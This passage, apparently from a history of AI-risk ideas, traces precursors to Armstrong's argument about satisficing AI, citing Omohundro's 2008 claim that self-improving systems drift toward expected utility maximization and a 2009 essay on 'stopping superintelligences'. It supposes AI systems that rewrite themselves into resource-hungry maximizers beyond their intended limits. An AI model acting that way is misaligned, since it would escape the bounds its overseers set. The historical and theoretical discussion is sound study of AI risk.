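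The people who most clearly anticipated Armstrong's argument were already writing about the risks of advanced AI. In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would tend to become expected utility maximizers, because other ways of choosing waste resources. His argument covers satisficers only as part of a much wider class. The commenter who warned Armstrong about maximizing helpers said they had already discussed the danger in a 2009 essay about "stopping superintelligences", which maximize until they meet some criterion and then stop. If that description is accurate, the essay met all three conditions two years before Armstrong.
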